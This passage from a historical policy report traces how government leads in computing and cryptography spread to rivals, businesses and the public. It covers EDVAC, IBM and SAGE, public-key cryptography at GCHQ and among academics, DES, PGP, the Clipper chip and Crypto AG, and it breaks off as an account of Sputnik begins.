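ENIAC was fast at calculating but slow to set up, because its operators had to reset switches and cables for each new problem. Eckert and Mauchly's group began planning a better machine, EDVAC, while they were still building ENIAC. John von Neumann, a mathematician who was also working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, joined their discussions in 1944. To avoid the slow setup, the group designed EDVAC to keep its program in memory along with the data. An operator could change the task by loading new instructions, and the machine could alter its own instructions as it ran.

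Von Neumann set out this design in 1945 in the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". Only his name was on it, though many of the ideas came from the whole group, and historians still argue over who deserves the credit. The draft circulated widely, and most computers still follow its basic plan.

The report also kept Eckert and Mauchly from getting a patent on EDVAC. They resigned from the university in the spring of 1946 after it pressed them to sign away their rights to the machine, and they started a company. The Army's lawyers then ruled that the ideas in von Neumann's draft belonged to the public because so much time had passed since it came out. Eckert and Mauchly had kept their rights to ENIAC, but a court struck down the ENIAC patent in 1973, partly because Mauchly had seen Atanasoff's adder in 1941. That decision ended a claim to royalties from the rest of the industry, but the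 Army lawyers' ruling probably did more to spread the technology, because it left other groups free to build stored-program computers from the start.

The Army and Navy's 1946 summer course at the university's Moore School spread the design further. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended, then went home and built EDSAC, which started running in 1949 and was probably the first working full-scale stored-program computer. James Pendergrass, a Navy codebreaker, also attended. He helped persuade his colleagues that one general-purpose computer could replace many of their specialised machines, and the Navy ordered one in 1947.

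Von Neumann then started his own computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The armed forces paid for much of it, and his contracts provided for sending the drawings to five other centres, including Los Alamos. Other groups built unofficial copies in Sweden, Israel, Australia and Moscow. A Russian translation of an American handbook on computers, published in 1952, also seems to have helped Soviet designers. The United States was thus giving its main rival useful information about computers only a few years after passing a law against sharing nuclear secrets with Britain.

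*Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) attributes this openness to the military's own needs. The American armed forces thought they would need a large industry and many trained researchers to get the most out of computers, and they could have neither if the designs stayed secret. In October 1945, before ENIAC was ready, participants at a meeting at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed declassifying the details of how it worked. The British and Soviet armed forces were much less open.

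Britain kept Colossus secret for about thirty years. Newman and the mathematician Alan Turing both worked on computers at Manchester after the war, so some of the experience survived, but they could not publish what Bletchley Park had done. Harry Fensom, one of the Colossus engineers, reused its technology in ERNIE, a machine that picks the winning numbers for Britain's Premium Bonds. Members of the public who watched ERNIE at work could not learn where its design had come from.

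American codebreakers did know about Colossus. Britain and the United States shared technical information fully during the war, and *Military Roots* reports that American engineers apparently built fairly faithful copies of Colossus's technology. Some engineers who worked on the US Navy's codebreaking machines later moved into business. One was Ralph Palmer, who led the change from relays to electronics at IBM, then the leading American maker of punched-card machines. It is unclear how much of what he brought to IBM came from Colossus, but the secrecy did more to keep the technology from British manufacturers than from some of their future American competitors.

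### The first buyers

At the end of the war, few people in business thought there was a market for computers. The Navy wanted to keep its codebreaking engineers together, and NCR declined to keep building machines for it. Two naval officers proposed a new company, Engineering Research Associates (ERA). Seventeen firms and several individuals refused to fund it before the officers found a backer with Navy connections. The Navy bent its rules to give ERA contracts without competition.

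ERA delivered the Navy's general-purpose computer, Atlas, in December 1950. A year later it got permission to sell a commercial version, but only one was built. ERA still took about 80 per cent of the money spent on computers in the United States up to the end of 1952, which made it the largest computer company of the time. Few businesses would have heard of it, because most of its work was for codebreakers.

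Eckert and Mauchly wanted to sell to ordinary businesses, but they needed the government too. The Census Bureau agreed to buy their computer, UNIVAC, and the National Bureau of Standards managed the purchase. To raise cash, they also built a small computer for a missile project at Northrop Aircraft. Northrop's fee was fixed at $100,000, but the computer cost them $278,000. In 1948 their company failed a security clearance, and by the time it was cleared it had lost several government contracts. They sold the company to Remington Rand, an office-machine maker, in early 1950.

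The Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC in 1951, and two more went to other government customers by the end of 1952. Remington Rand did not sell one to a business until 1954, when General Electric bought one, according to History of Computer Communications. Remington Rand eventually built 46 UNIVACs.

J. Lyons, a British company that ran a chain of tea shops, had put a computer to work in its own business three years before General Electric did. Lyons had an enormous amount of paperwork because it sold vast numbers of cheap items. Two of its managers went to the United States in 1947 to look at office methods and learned there about Wilkes's project in Cambridge. Lyons gave Wilkes £3,000 towards EDSAC and in return used the design for its own machine, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office). In November 1951 LEO began calculating the value of the company's bakery output every week. It later handled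 the payroll and did calculations for other organisations, and in 1954 Lyons set up a subsidiary to sell computers.

LEO is the best evidence that business would have taken up computers without military customers. Lyons saw a use for the machine and paid for it from its own profits. But LEO was based on EDSAC, which followed the EDVAC design funded by the US Army, so Lyons did not have to pay for the riskiest part of the work.

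IBM was more cautious than Lyons. Its managers saw no commercial market for computers, and its senior engineers advised against building one for the government in case this weakened its patents. IBM changed course because of the Korean War. Thomas Watson Jr., the son of IBM's head, had his staff survey the government's needs and persuaded his father that there was enough demand for about twenty machines. IBM called the machine the Defense Calculator and later renamed it the 701. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore assured IBM that each would take at least one. IBM had built nineteen by 1954, and most went to military agencies, weapons laboratories and aircraft companies. IBM rented out the 701 for $20,000 a month, compared with around $300 for its other machines.

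Even IBM's first mass-produced computer, the smaller 650 model announced in 1953, depended partly on the state. IBM expected to sell 250, and its Washington office's promise that fifty would go to the government helped convince the company to produce it. According to Mowery, IBM sold 1,800, mostly to businesses.

### How much the government paid for

The economist Flamm made the standard estimates of the government's share of American computing. The table combines figures from his *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* with other figures of his that Mowery cites.

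| What the government paid for or owned | When | Federal share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer research and development at seven large firms | 1949–59 | 59% |
| Research and development at computer makers | Mid-1960s | About a third |
| The same | 1980 | 13% |
| The same | 1997 | 0.4% |
| Computers installed in the United States | 1966 | At most 10% |
| Sales of computers in the highest-performance class | 1972 | Over 40% |
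| The same | 1980 | Just over 13% |

The US government's share of computers in use fell much faster than its share of research funding. In the mid-1960s it had at most one computer in ten but still paid for about a third of the manufacturers' research. Taxpayers had therefore partly paid to develop the computers that businesses bought in those years.

These percentages also leave out much of the government's influence, because it shaped the industry as a buyer as well as by funding research. About eighty organisations made computers in the United States during the 1950s, and for most of them, the military or its contractors funded or bought the first machines. Texas Instruments used mostly its own money to invent the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, because it expected large military orders. The government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States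 in 1962. As manufacturers gained experience, their costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time total output doubled, and by 1978 the government's share of purchases was 10 per cent.

American forces were also willing to buy from new companies, whereas European defence ministries mostly gave their money to established suppliers. The Americans worried about depending on one supplier, so they required a company that sold them a chip to share its design with a second manufacturer. Mowery credits this rule with spreading knowledge that firms would otherwise have kept to themselves.

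### From the Air Force to IBM

The largest computing project of the 1950s was SAGE, an air-defence network that gathered radar reports and helped officers direct fighters against Soviet bombers. It grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had begun building for a Navy flight simulator. The Navy tired of the cost, but the Air Force, alarmed by the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, began funding the project.

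IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million from them. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 of its employees worked on the project. The Air Force opened the first SAGE centre in 1958 and the last of 23 in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then long-range missiles were a greater threat than bombers, and SAGE could not stop them.

The companies gained more from SAGE than the Air Force did. IBM gained experience in making magnetic-core memory, which became the standard kind for about the next fifteen years, and it applied what it had learned to the airline reservation system it built with American Airlines. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, said that he founded the Digital Equipment Corporation entirely on Whirlwind technology. The System Development Corporation, a non-profit that wrote the SAGE software, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963,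 and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. It did not try to keep them, because it considered training programmers for the country part of its job.

By the 1960s IBM had roughly 70 per cent of the American computer market by value. This lead came partly from SAGE, but also from IBM's older punched-card business. Remington Rand had an early start, as it bought ERA in 1952 and so owned both of the leading computer companies, but IBM overtook it within a few years. IBM already had far more punched-card customers and a sales force that knew what they needed. *Computing the American Way* traces IBM, Burroughs, NCR and Remington Rand back to the office-machine boom of the late nineteenth century. Government orders got these companies to make computers, and their older strengths in business did much to decide which of them won.

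The federal government had also been trying to limit the market power of IBM and the telephone company AT&T. In 1956, it settled antitrust cases against both companies with court orders known as consent decrees. IBM had to license its patents at low royalties, and AT&T had to stay in telecommunications and license its existing patents to everyone.

The AT&T decree mattered to computing because AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors do the same job as vacuum tubes but are smaller, cooler and more reliable. Bell's managers had worried that the military would classify the invention, and in June 1948 they gave officers a private demonstration, partly to find out whether it would. The officers did not ask for secrecy, and the armed forces later helped pay to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a transistor symposium. In 1952 companies could buy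 a licence for $25,000, and by 1954 Texas Instruments was selling silicon transistors. AT&T was therefore sharing the technology at least two years before the decree, partly because it feared the antitrust case. The decree made the policy permanent and kept AT&T from competing with its licensees in most markets.

A large effect on IBM's position is harder to find. The 1956 decree gave competitors access to its patents, and IBM was probably less willing to sue over infringement, but it still dominated the market a decade later. Customers valued its service and software, which the decree did not transfer to competitors. Mowery finds that antitrust pressure had a larger effect in the late 1960s, when the threat of another case encouraged IBM to stop including software in the price of its machines. Independent companies could then sell programs to IBM's customers.

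### First in line for the fastest machines

Businesses soon had far more computers than the government, but weapons laboratories and codebreakers kept getting the most powerful ones. Flamm writes that through the 1950s and 1960s the main funder of what were later called supercomputers was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, was the second-largest government funder of computer research.

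In 1955 the Livermore laboratory sought bids for a supercomputer that used transistors instead of tubes, which no large computer then did, and ordered it from Remington Rand. IBM began its Stretch computer for Los Alamos in 1956 and installed it in 1961. It built seven more, and about half of the eight machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The laboratories bought the leading models of the next fifteen years, including the Control Data 6600 and the Cray-1. The first Cray-1 went to Los Alamos in 1976, although the Commission had not paid to develop it. By then the laboratories could rely on private companies to build what they wanted, because the companies knew the laboratories would buy it.

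Weapons scientists had been getting new computers first for about thirty years, counting from ENIAC's hydrogen bomb calculation. They had each model to themselves only briefly, because companies sold it to other customers soon after the first delivery. Academic researchers waited longer because the machines were expensive. In 1985 the National Science Foundation started a large programme to give university scientists outside defence and nuclear weapons research access to supercomputers.

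By the 1970s the state was falling behind in ordinary chips. Military equipment took so long to design and buy that its components were often worse than those in commercial products. In 1980 the Pentagon tried to close the gap with a six-year programme to develop fast military chips, budgeted at a little over $200 million. According to Mowery, it took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its goals. The government was now too small a customer to set the direction of the industry it had helped to create.

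### Who kept the advantage

Britain's advantage was brief. Colossus helped it read German army messages for the last fifteen months of the war in Europe, when the enemy had nothing comparable. British codebreakers kept some of the machines running until 1960. After the war British engineers built some of the best early computers, and Lyons had a head start in business computing, but British manufacturers never came close to IBM. Secrecy about Colossus probably played a small part, but the size of the American market and of American military orders mattered much more. Mowery adds that western European governments protected their own computer makers from imports, which raised prices and slowed the spread of computers among their businesses.

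The American government had better computers than the Soviet Union throughout the early Cold War, and used them for codebreaking, air defence and weapons design. They may not have given it a lasting lead. American scientists used ENIAC for hydrogen bomb calculations in 1945, but the Soviets had only a handful of computers when they tested a true fusion bomb in 1955, three years after the first American test. Better computers made the calculations quicker, but a rival with able mathematicians could manage with less computing power.

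American companies kept their advantage much longer. They dominated the industry by the late 1950s. In *The Effects of Military and Other Government Spending on the Computer Industry*, Schechter (1989) expected them to stay ahead for the near future, although their lead had shrunk. In 1999, the National Research Council still described them as dominant in the world market. The government gained from having the best suppliers at home, but it had to share them with everyone who could pay. It had partly chosen this outcome by publishing designs, funding new firms and forcing the largest companies to license their patents.

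### The three lags

| Lag | Reading | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lag | About seven years | Colossus working, December 1943; first Soviet electronic computer, MESM, runs a program in Kiev, November 1950 |
| Commercial lag | Just under eight years | LEO begins regular work for Lyons, November 1951 |
| Public lag | About 31 years | The Altair 8800, a computer kit for hobbyists, goes on sale, January 1975 |

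Britain built Colossus to help defeat Germany, which never had an electronic computer during the war. The United States had one two years after Britain, but this does not count as a rival lag because the two were allies and shared their codebreaking technology. The Soviet Union had one five years after ENIAC.

The public lag is long because computers were expensive. From the mid-1950s on, an organisation that could afford the rent needed no special permission to use one, and BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961), an Army survey, found that manufacturers had already produced several thousand large systems. Individuals had to wait until a whole processor fitted on a chip that a hobbyist could afford, though no ban stopped them from owning a computer before then.

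## Cryptography

Public-key cryptography now protects most of what people do online. Mathematicians working for the British government invented it between 1970 and 1974 and kept it secret. American academics had invented it again by 1977, and they published it. The US government then spent more than twenty years trying to limit the spread of strong encryption, with little lasting success. It had much more success secretly owning, with West Germany, a company that sold cipher machines to other governments.

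### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, and a key is the secret setting it uses. In one of the oldest ciphers, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a key of 3, CAB becomes FDE, and a reader who knows the key moves each letter back three places. Modern designers assume that an enemy will learn the method, so a cipher must be secure even when only the key is secret.

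Until the 1970s, the sender and reader of an encrypted message needed the same key, and somebody had to deliver it secretly beforehand. The British cryptographer James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that by the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of keys. Computer networks would make this worse. Diffie and Hellman pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that a network of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately. A thousand people would need 499,500 keys, and two businesses that had never dealt with each other would have to wait for a courier before their first conversation.

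Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys, a public one that scrambles messages and a private one that unscrambles them. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares the public key to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office, and Alice snaps one shut on a box she is sending him. Anyone can close the padlock, but only Bob has the key to open it, which he never has to send to anybody.

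### RSA with small numbers

The best-known public-key system is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It uses prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose Bob wants to send Alice the number 7.

1. Alice chooses two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 55.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 4 × 10 = 40.
3. She chooses 3 as her public exponent. Her private exponent is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when she divides it by 40.
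4. She publishes 55 and 3, and keeps everything else secret.
5. Bob works out 7³ = 343 and divides it by 55. The remainder is 13, which he sends.
6. Alice raises 13 to the power 27 and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, Bob's message.

Alice can find the remainder when 13²⁷ is divided by 55 without writing out the 31-digit number. She squares repeatedly and keeps only the remainder each time: 13² leaves 4, 13⁴ leaves 16, 13⁸ leaves 36 and 13¹⁶ leaves 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, she then multiplies 31, 36, 4 and 13 and divides by 55, which leaves 7.

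An eavesdropper sees the public key, 55 and 3, and the encrypted message, 13. The obvious way to find the private exponent is to split 55 into its two primes. This is easy for 55 but extremely hard for large numbers. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman recommended primes of 100 digits each in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. A fast computer of the time could encrypt a 200-digit message in a few seconds, but nobody knew how to recover the primes in a reasonable time. Mathematicians split a 200-digit number of this kind in 2005, and users now choose numbers of more than 600 digits.

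Alice can also use the same keys in reverse to sign a message. If she applies her private exponent to the message 7, she gets the signature 28. Anyone can apply her public exponent to 28 and get 7 back, which shows that the message came from someone who has her private key.

### The double discovery

Ellis worked at GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, in the part that made codes for the British government. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people could not communicate secretly without first sharing a secret. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report that proposed a way to secure telephone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line, which would drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper. The receiver knew what noise he had added, so he could subtract it. Ellis saw that the receiver did not need to share a secret with the sender, because the receiver was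 taking part in the encryption himself.

One night in bed Ellis asked himself whether ordinary written messages could work the same way, and he proved within minutes that they could. His proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, used three tables of numbers that an enemy could also have. The receiver picks a secret number, looks up the matching number in the first table and sends that to the sender, who uses it with the second table to scramble the message. The receiver unscrambles the message with the third table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, the enemy can't work backwards to the secret number. The tables were far too big to build, and Ellis did not know enough number theory to replace them with a formula.

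Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, found a formula in November 1973. It was the same as RSA, except that Cocks used the modulus, n, as the public exponent. Two months later Malcolm Williamson had a second method. In the version he later simplified, two people agree openly on a starting number and a number to divide by. Each raises the starting number to a secret power, divides the result by the agreed number, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number he received to his own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as a key.

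Whitfield Diffie knew none of this. In September 1974, according to Nextgov's *How the Encryption Revolution Almost Didn't Happen* (2014), he was crossing the United States to talk to anyone who could help him think about cryptography. At Stanford he found Martin Hellman. In June 1976 they published the idea of a public key, and in November the same key exchange that Williamson had found. They had no complete public-key cipher, but their article led the three MIT researchers to look for one.

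| | GCHQ, in secret | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a public key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly three and a half years |
| Simple key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months |

The last lead is measured from Williamson's written account, and Ellis says that Williamson had the idea much earlier.

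GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997, when it released the history that Ellis had written ten years earlier. Ellis had died a few days before the release (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. When Ellis and Diffie met in 1982, Ellis kept the secret but told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did" (The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*).

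### Why GCHQ did so little with its lead

One reason was doubt about whether the system was secure. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) explained that he had put off writing up his simpler method partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He could not prove that the method was secure, which worried him even though he admitted that nobody could prove this for GCHQ's ordinary ciphers either. In a paper of December 1977, Ellis reported that many people thought an enemy might pose as the receiver and so make the system unusable.

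The cost of computing was another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce one 1,600-bit key. But he thought that special hardware could easily keep up with a telegraph line, and concluded that GCHQ could build the system with the technology it had. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) puts more weight on the expense of processing and adds that the internet later made the method essential.

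Hannigan's point about the internet probably explains the most. A government can afford couriers, and it knows in advance which embassies and army units will need keys. Public-key cryptography is most useful to people who have never met, such as a shopper and a website, and GCHQ did not serve them. Hannigan also concedes that the agency was "not instinctively keen to share" with academics. Secrecy therefore kept the invention from the people who needed it most, and from outside mathematicians who could have tested it and settled some of Williamson's doubts. The academics soon had ideas that GCHQ had missed. Ellis admits that nobody there had anticipated a family of public-key ciphers that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published in 1978, although these turned out to be weak.

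### The secret inside the Data Encryption Standard

A secret way of breaking ciphers is more useful to an intelligence agency than a secret way of making them, because it works best while the ciphers' users don't know about it. IBM and the NSA kept one such method secret for about sixteen years.

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the command to dispense cash and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, had hidden a weakness in it.

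DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits. In each of sixteen rounds, the computer mixes part of the block with part of the key and then replaces groups of bits using fixed tables called S-boxes. The S-boxes provide most of the security, because the other steps are simple enough to undo with algebra.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, presented a new attack on such ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The computer mixes both with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them, just as adding the same unknown number to 10 and 14 leaves them 4 apart. The S-boxes change the difference, but unevenly. For one particular difference going into the first S-box, 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs come out with the same new difference, while an even spread would give 2. An attacker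 can therefore predict a likely path for the difference through many rounds. Most pairs of messages stray from the path, but those that follow it reveal something about the key, and over a very large number of pairs the correct key bits come up most often.

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) broke a version of DES with eight rounds in under two minutes on a personal computer. With all sixteen rounds, their attack was slower than trying every key. They later improved it, but it still required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, so it was not a practical threat.

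Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team that designed DES had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the method and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith was on the team and was defending his own work, but the S-boxes resist the attack much better than random tables would, which supports his account.

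The public does not know how much the NSA gained from those sixteen years, but other designers certainly produced vulnerable ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT produced a cipher called FEAL, which its creators described as better than DES in several respects. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke the first version with a related method, using between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages.

### The 56-bit key

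The NSA strengthened DES against clever attacks but also wanted a shorter key, which would make it easier to break by trying every key. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in an article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit length allows about 72 quadrillion keys, 256 times as many as 48 bits and 1/256 as many as 64 bits.

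Diffie and Hellman objected that a 56-bit key was too short. They estimated that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in a day, at a cost of about $5,000 per key found. The NSA was one of the very few organisations that could have paid for this in the 1970s. Defenders of the standard thought that a real machine would cost far more and take years to build.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. No public record shows whether the NSA had built such a machine earlier. If it had, it could have read DES messages that almost nobody else could, but it would have lost that advantage as computing became cheaper.

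The government had already begun looking for a replacement, and this time it held an open competition and published the designers' reasons. Two Belgians designed the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The US government was using a foreign academic cipher to protect its own data within about 25 years of a dispute over whether academics should study ciphers at all.

### From academic papers to PGP

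That dispute had begun with the publication of public-key cryptography. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how NSA officials, afraid that foreign governments would become harder to spy on, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. The Foundation had partly funded Diffie and Hellman's work and the RSA research, and the US Navy had also helped fund RSA.

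In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned symposium on cryptography might break arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. The NSA then tried talking to academics, and from 1979 the two sides worked out a limited system of security reviews for research papers. Vermeer considers this the most successful period of American policy on encryption, because researchers accepted that the NSA had a legitimate concern. The agreement did not cover companies, which soon wanted to sell encryption worldwide.

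American law classed encryption products as munitions, and exporting them required a licence, which the government generally refused if the encryption was strong. The law never banned people from using strong encryption within the United States. Companies could avoid the export restrictions by weakening the version they sold abroad, and from 1992 they could get quick approval for keys of 40 bits. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations available to him at work.

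Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their e-mail on a home computer. He rushed out the first version in June 1991 because a Senate bill urged communications companies to ensure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann gave the program away without asking for a licence, a friend put it on American computer networks, and copies reached other countries almost immediately.

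PGP encrypted each message with a faster cipher than RSA and used RSA only to send the short key, as Rivest and colleagues had suggested. Zimmermann had designed the faster cipher himself, and Biham soon found serious flaws in it. The second version of PGP, released in September 1992, used a Swiss cipher instead. The Swiss cipher's designers had revised it in 1991 to resist differential cryptanalysis, which they could do only because Biham and Shamir had published the attack. Volunteers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write the second version of PGP and released it from there, so nobody had to export it from the United States.

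The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence. RSA Data Security, which controlled the American patent on RSA, also accused him of infringing it. MIT resolved the patent dispute in 1994 by distributing a licensed version to Americans. In 1995, MIT Press published the whole program as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed pages. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. In 1997, volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed code.

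### The Clipper chip

While Customs was investigating Zimmermann, the White House tried to offer the public strong encryption that the government could still read. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which was meant for telephones and used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy between two federal agencies. Before a call, the chip sent out an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could get both halves of the chip's key, recover the key for the call and listen in.

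Buyers had little reason to want the Clipper chip. Foreign customers would be paying for a telephone that the American government could tap, and Americans who wanted privacy could already get PGP for free. Cryptographers could not check the chip's cipher because it was secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the block of data that police needed to recover the key. A user could try false blocks until the chip accepted one, usually in under an hour, and then use the NSA's strong cipher with no way for police to get the key.

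The government bought several thousand Clipper telephones and almost nobody else bought any. By 1996 the scheme had failed, though officials kept proposing other ways to store copies of people's keys. In Britain, GCHQ had invented public-key encryption but by March 1997 had still not told the public. Before that year's election, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, it was pressing ministers to outlaw the technology unless the government held everyone's private keys. The proposal ministers published in March was milder and would have required companies offering encryption services to have a licence.

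### The end of export controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and an article explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's help, arguing that computer code is speech and that the licence was therefore censorship. A federal judge agreed with him in 1996, and so did two of the three judges on an appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before they could, and Bernstein never got a final ruling.

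Companies put more pressure on the government than the courts did. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption by the mid-1990s, and American software firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who could sell strong encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules that year and raised the permitted key lengths in stages. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government.

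Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but determined users, who worried the NSA most, could get it anyway. PGP's history supports both claims, since anybody could download it but few people bothered. The government tolerated that leak for more than eight years. It relaxed the controls when encryption had become a standard part of web browsers and the controls were hurting a large American industry.

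The policy also did lasting damage. Programmers had built the weak export ciphers into common internet software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use them. Vermeer adds that the government, and the NSA in particular, lost a good deal of trust because of the long conflict.

### Crypto AG

Export controls on ciphers fail if people can get a good one elsewhere. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, got around this by selling ciphers themselves.

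Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the US Army during World War II, and from the 1950s he had an understanding with American intelligence about which countries would get his best models. In June 1970, five months after Ellis circulated his proof, the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the purchase in February 2020, relying largely on an internal CIA history.

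Crypto AG's owners sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. NSA experts designed or altered the ciphers so that they looked strong but the agency could break them quickly. Most of the company's employees did not know this. More than 120 countries bought its machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships, and many paid well for them. During the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

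Customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the rigging. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA soon afterwards. The CIA kept the company until 2018, then broke it up and sold it. The Soviet Union and China had never trusted Crypto AG enough to buy from it, so the scheme gave the United States little direct access to the messages of its main rivals.

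The two agencies did not have a monopoly on cryptography. For most of those 48 years, their customers could have read about strong ciphers in academic journals and hired mathematicians to build one. Most governments found it easier to buy a machine from a neutral country with a good reputation, and they had no simple way to check it. PGP's users were better off because Zimmermann published his code, which allowed Biham to find the flaws in it. The agencies' advantage therefore lasted as long as buyers trusted a supplier whose work they could not inspect.

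### The lags

The three lags need to be measured separately here, because people knew how public-key cryptography worked long before they had products that used it, and had those products before they could freely export them. Except for differential cryptanalysis, the lags are counted from November 1973, when Cocks devised the first working public-key method.

| Lag | Reading | Dates |
|---|---|---|
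| Rival lag, knowing the method | Nearly three and a half years | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman describe RSA, April 1977 |
| Rival lag, differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | IBM knows it by 1974; Biham and Shamir present it, 1990 |
| Commercial lag, having a product | About 16 years | Lotus Notes, the first widely used business software with public-key encryption, goes on sale, December 1989 |
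| Public lag, having a product | About 17 and a half years | PGP, June 1991 |
| Public lag, being allowed to export it | About 26 years | New US export rules, January 2000 |

The first two rows list academics as the rivals because there is no public evidence of when the Soviet Union had either method. Soviet codebreakers might have found one of them earlier and kept it secret, as GCHQ did. The date for permission depends on the country. The US government let Americans use PGP at home from the day it came out, whereas France did not let people use strong encryption freely until 1999.

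## Satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The United States followed less than four months later, on January 31, 1958, whereas the Soviets had needed four years to match the American atomic bomb. American intelligence had photographs from orbit by August 1960, but private customers could not buy satellite photographs sharp enough to show a car clearly until an American company launched IKONOS in 1999. A private firm was first in satellite communications, but Congress then gave the international business to another company.

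### Sputnik and the right to fly over

Sputnik was an 84-kilogram metal ball that sent out radio beeps for three weeks. It alarmed Americans mostly because the rocket that launched it was an intercontinental missile, which could also carry a warhead.

The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun, who had designed Germany's V-2, fired a rocket more than 3,000 miles. With a live top stage instead of a dummy, it might have put a small satellite into orbit. But the Eisenhower administration had assigned the satellite launch to Vanguard, a Navy project that used a research rocket. The administration eventually wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space, and nobody had settled whether a satellite could legally cross another country without permission. A scientific satellite looked like the safest way to set a precedent.

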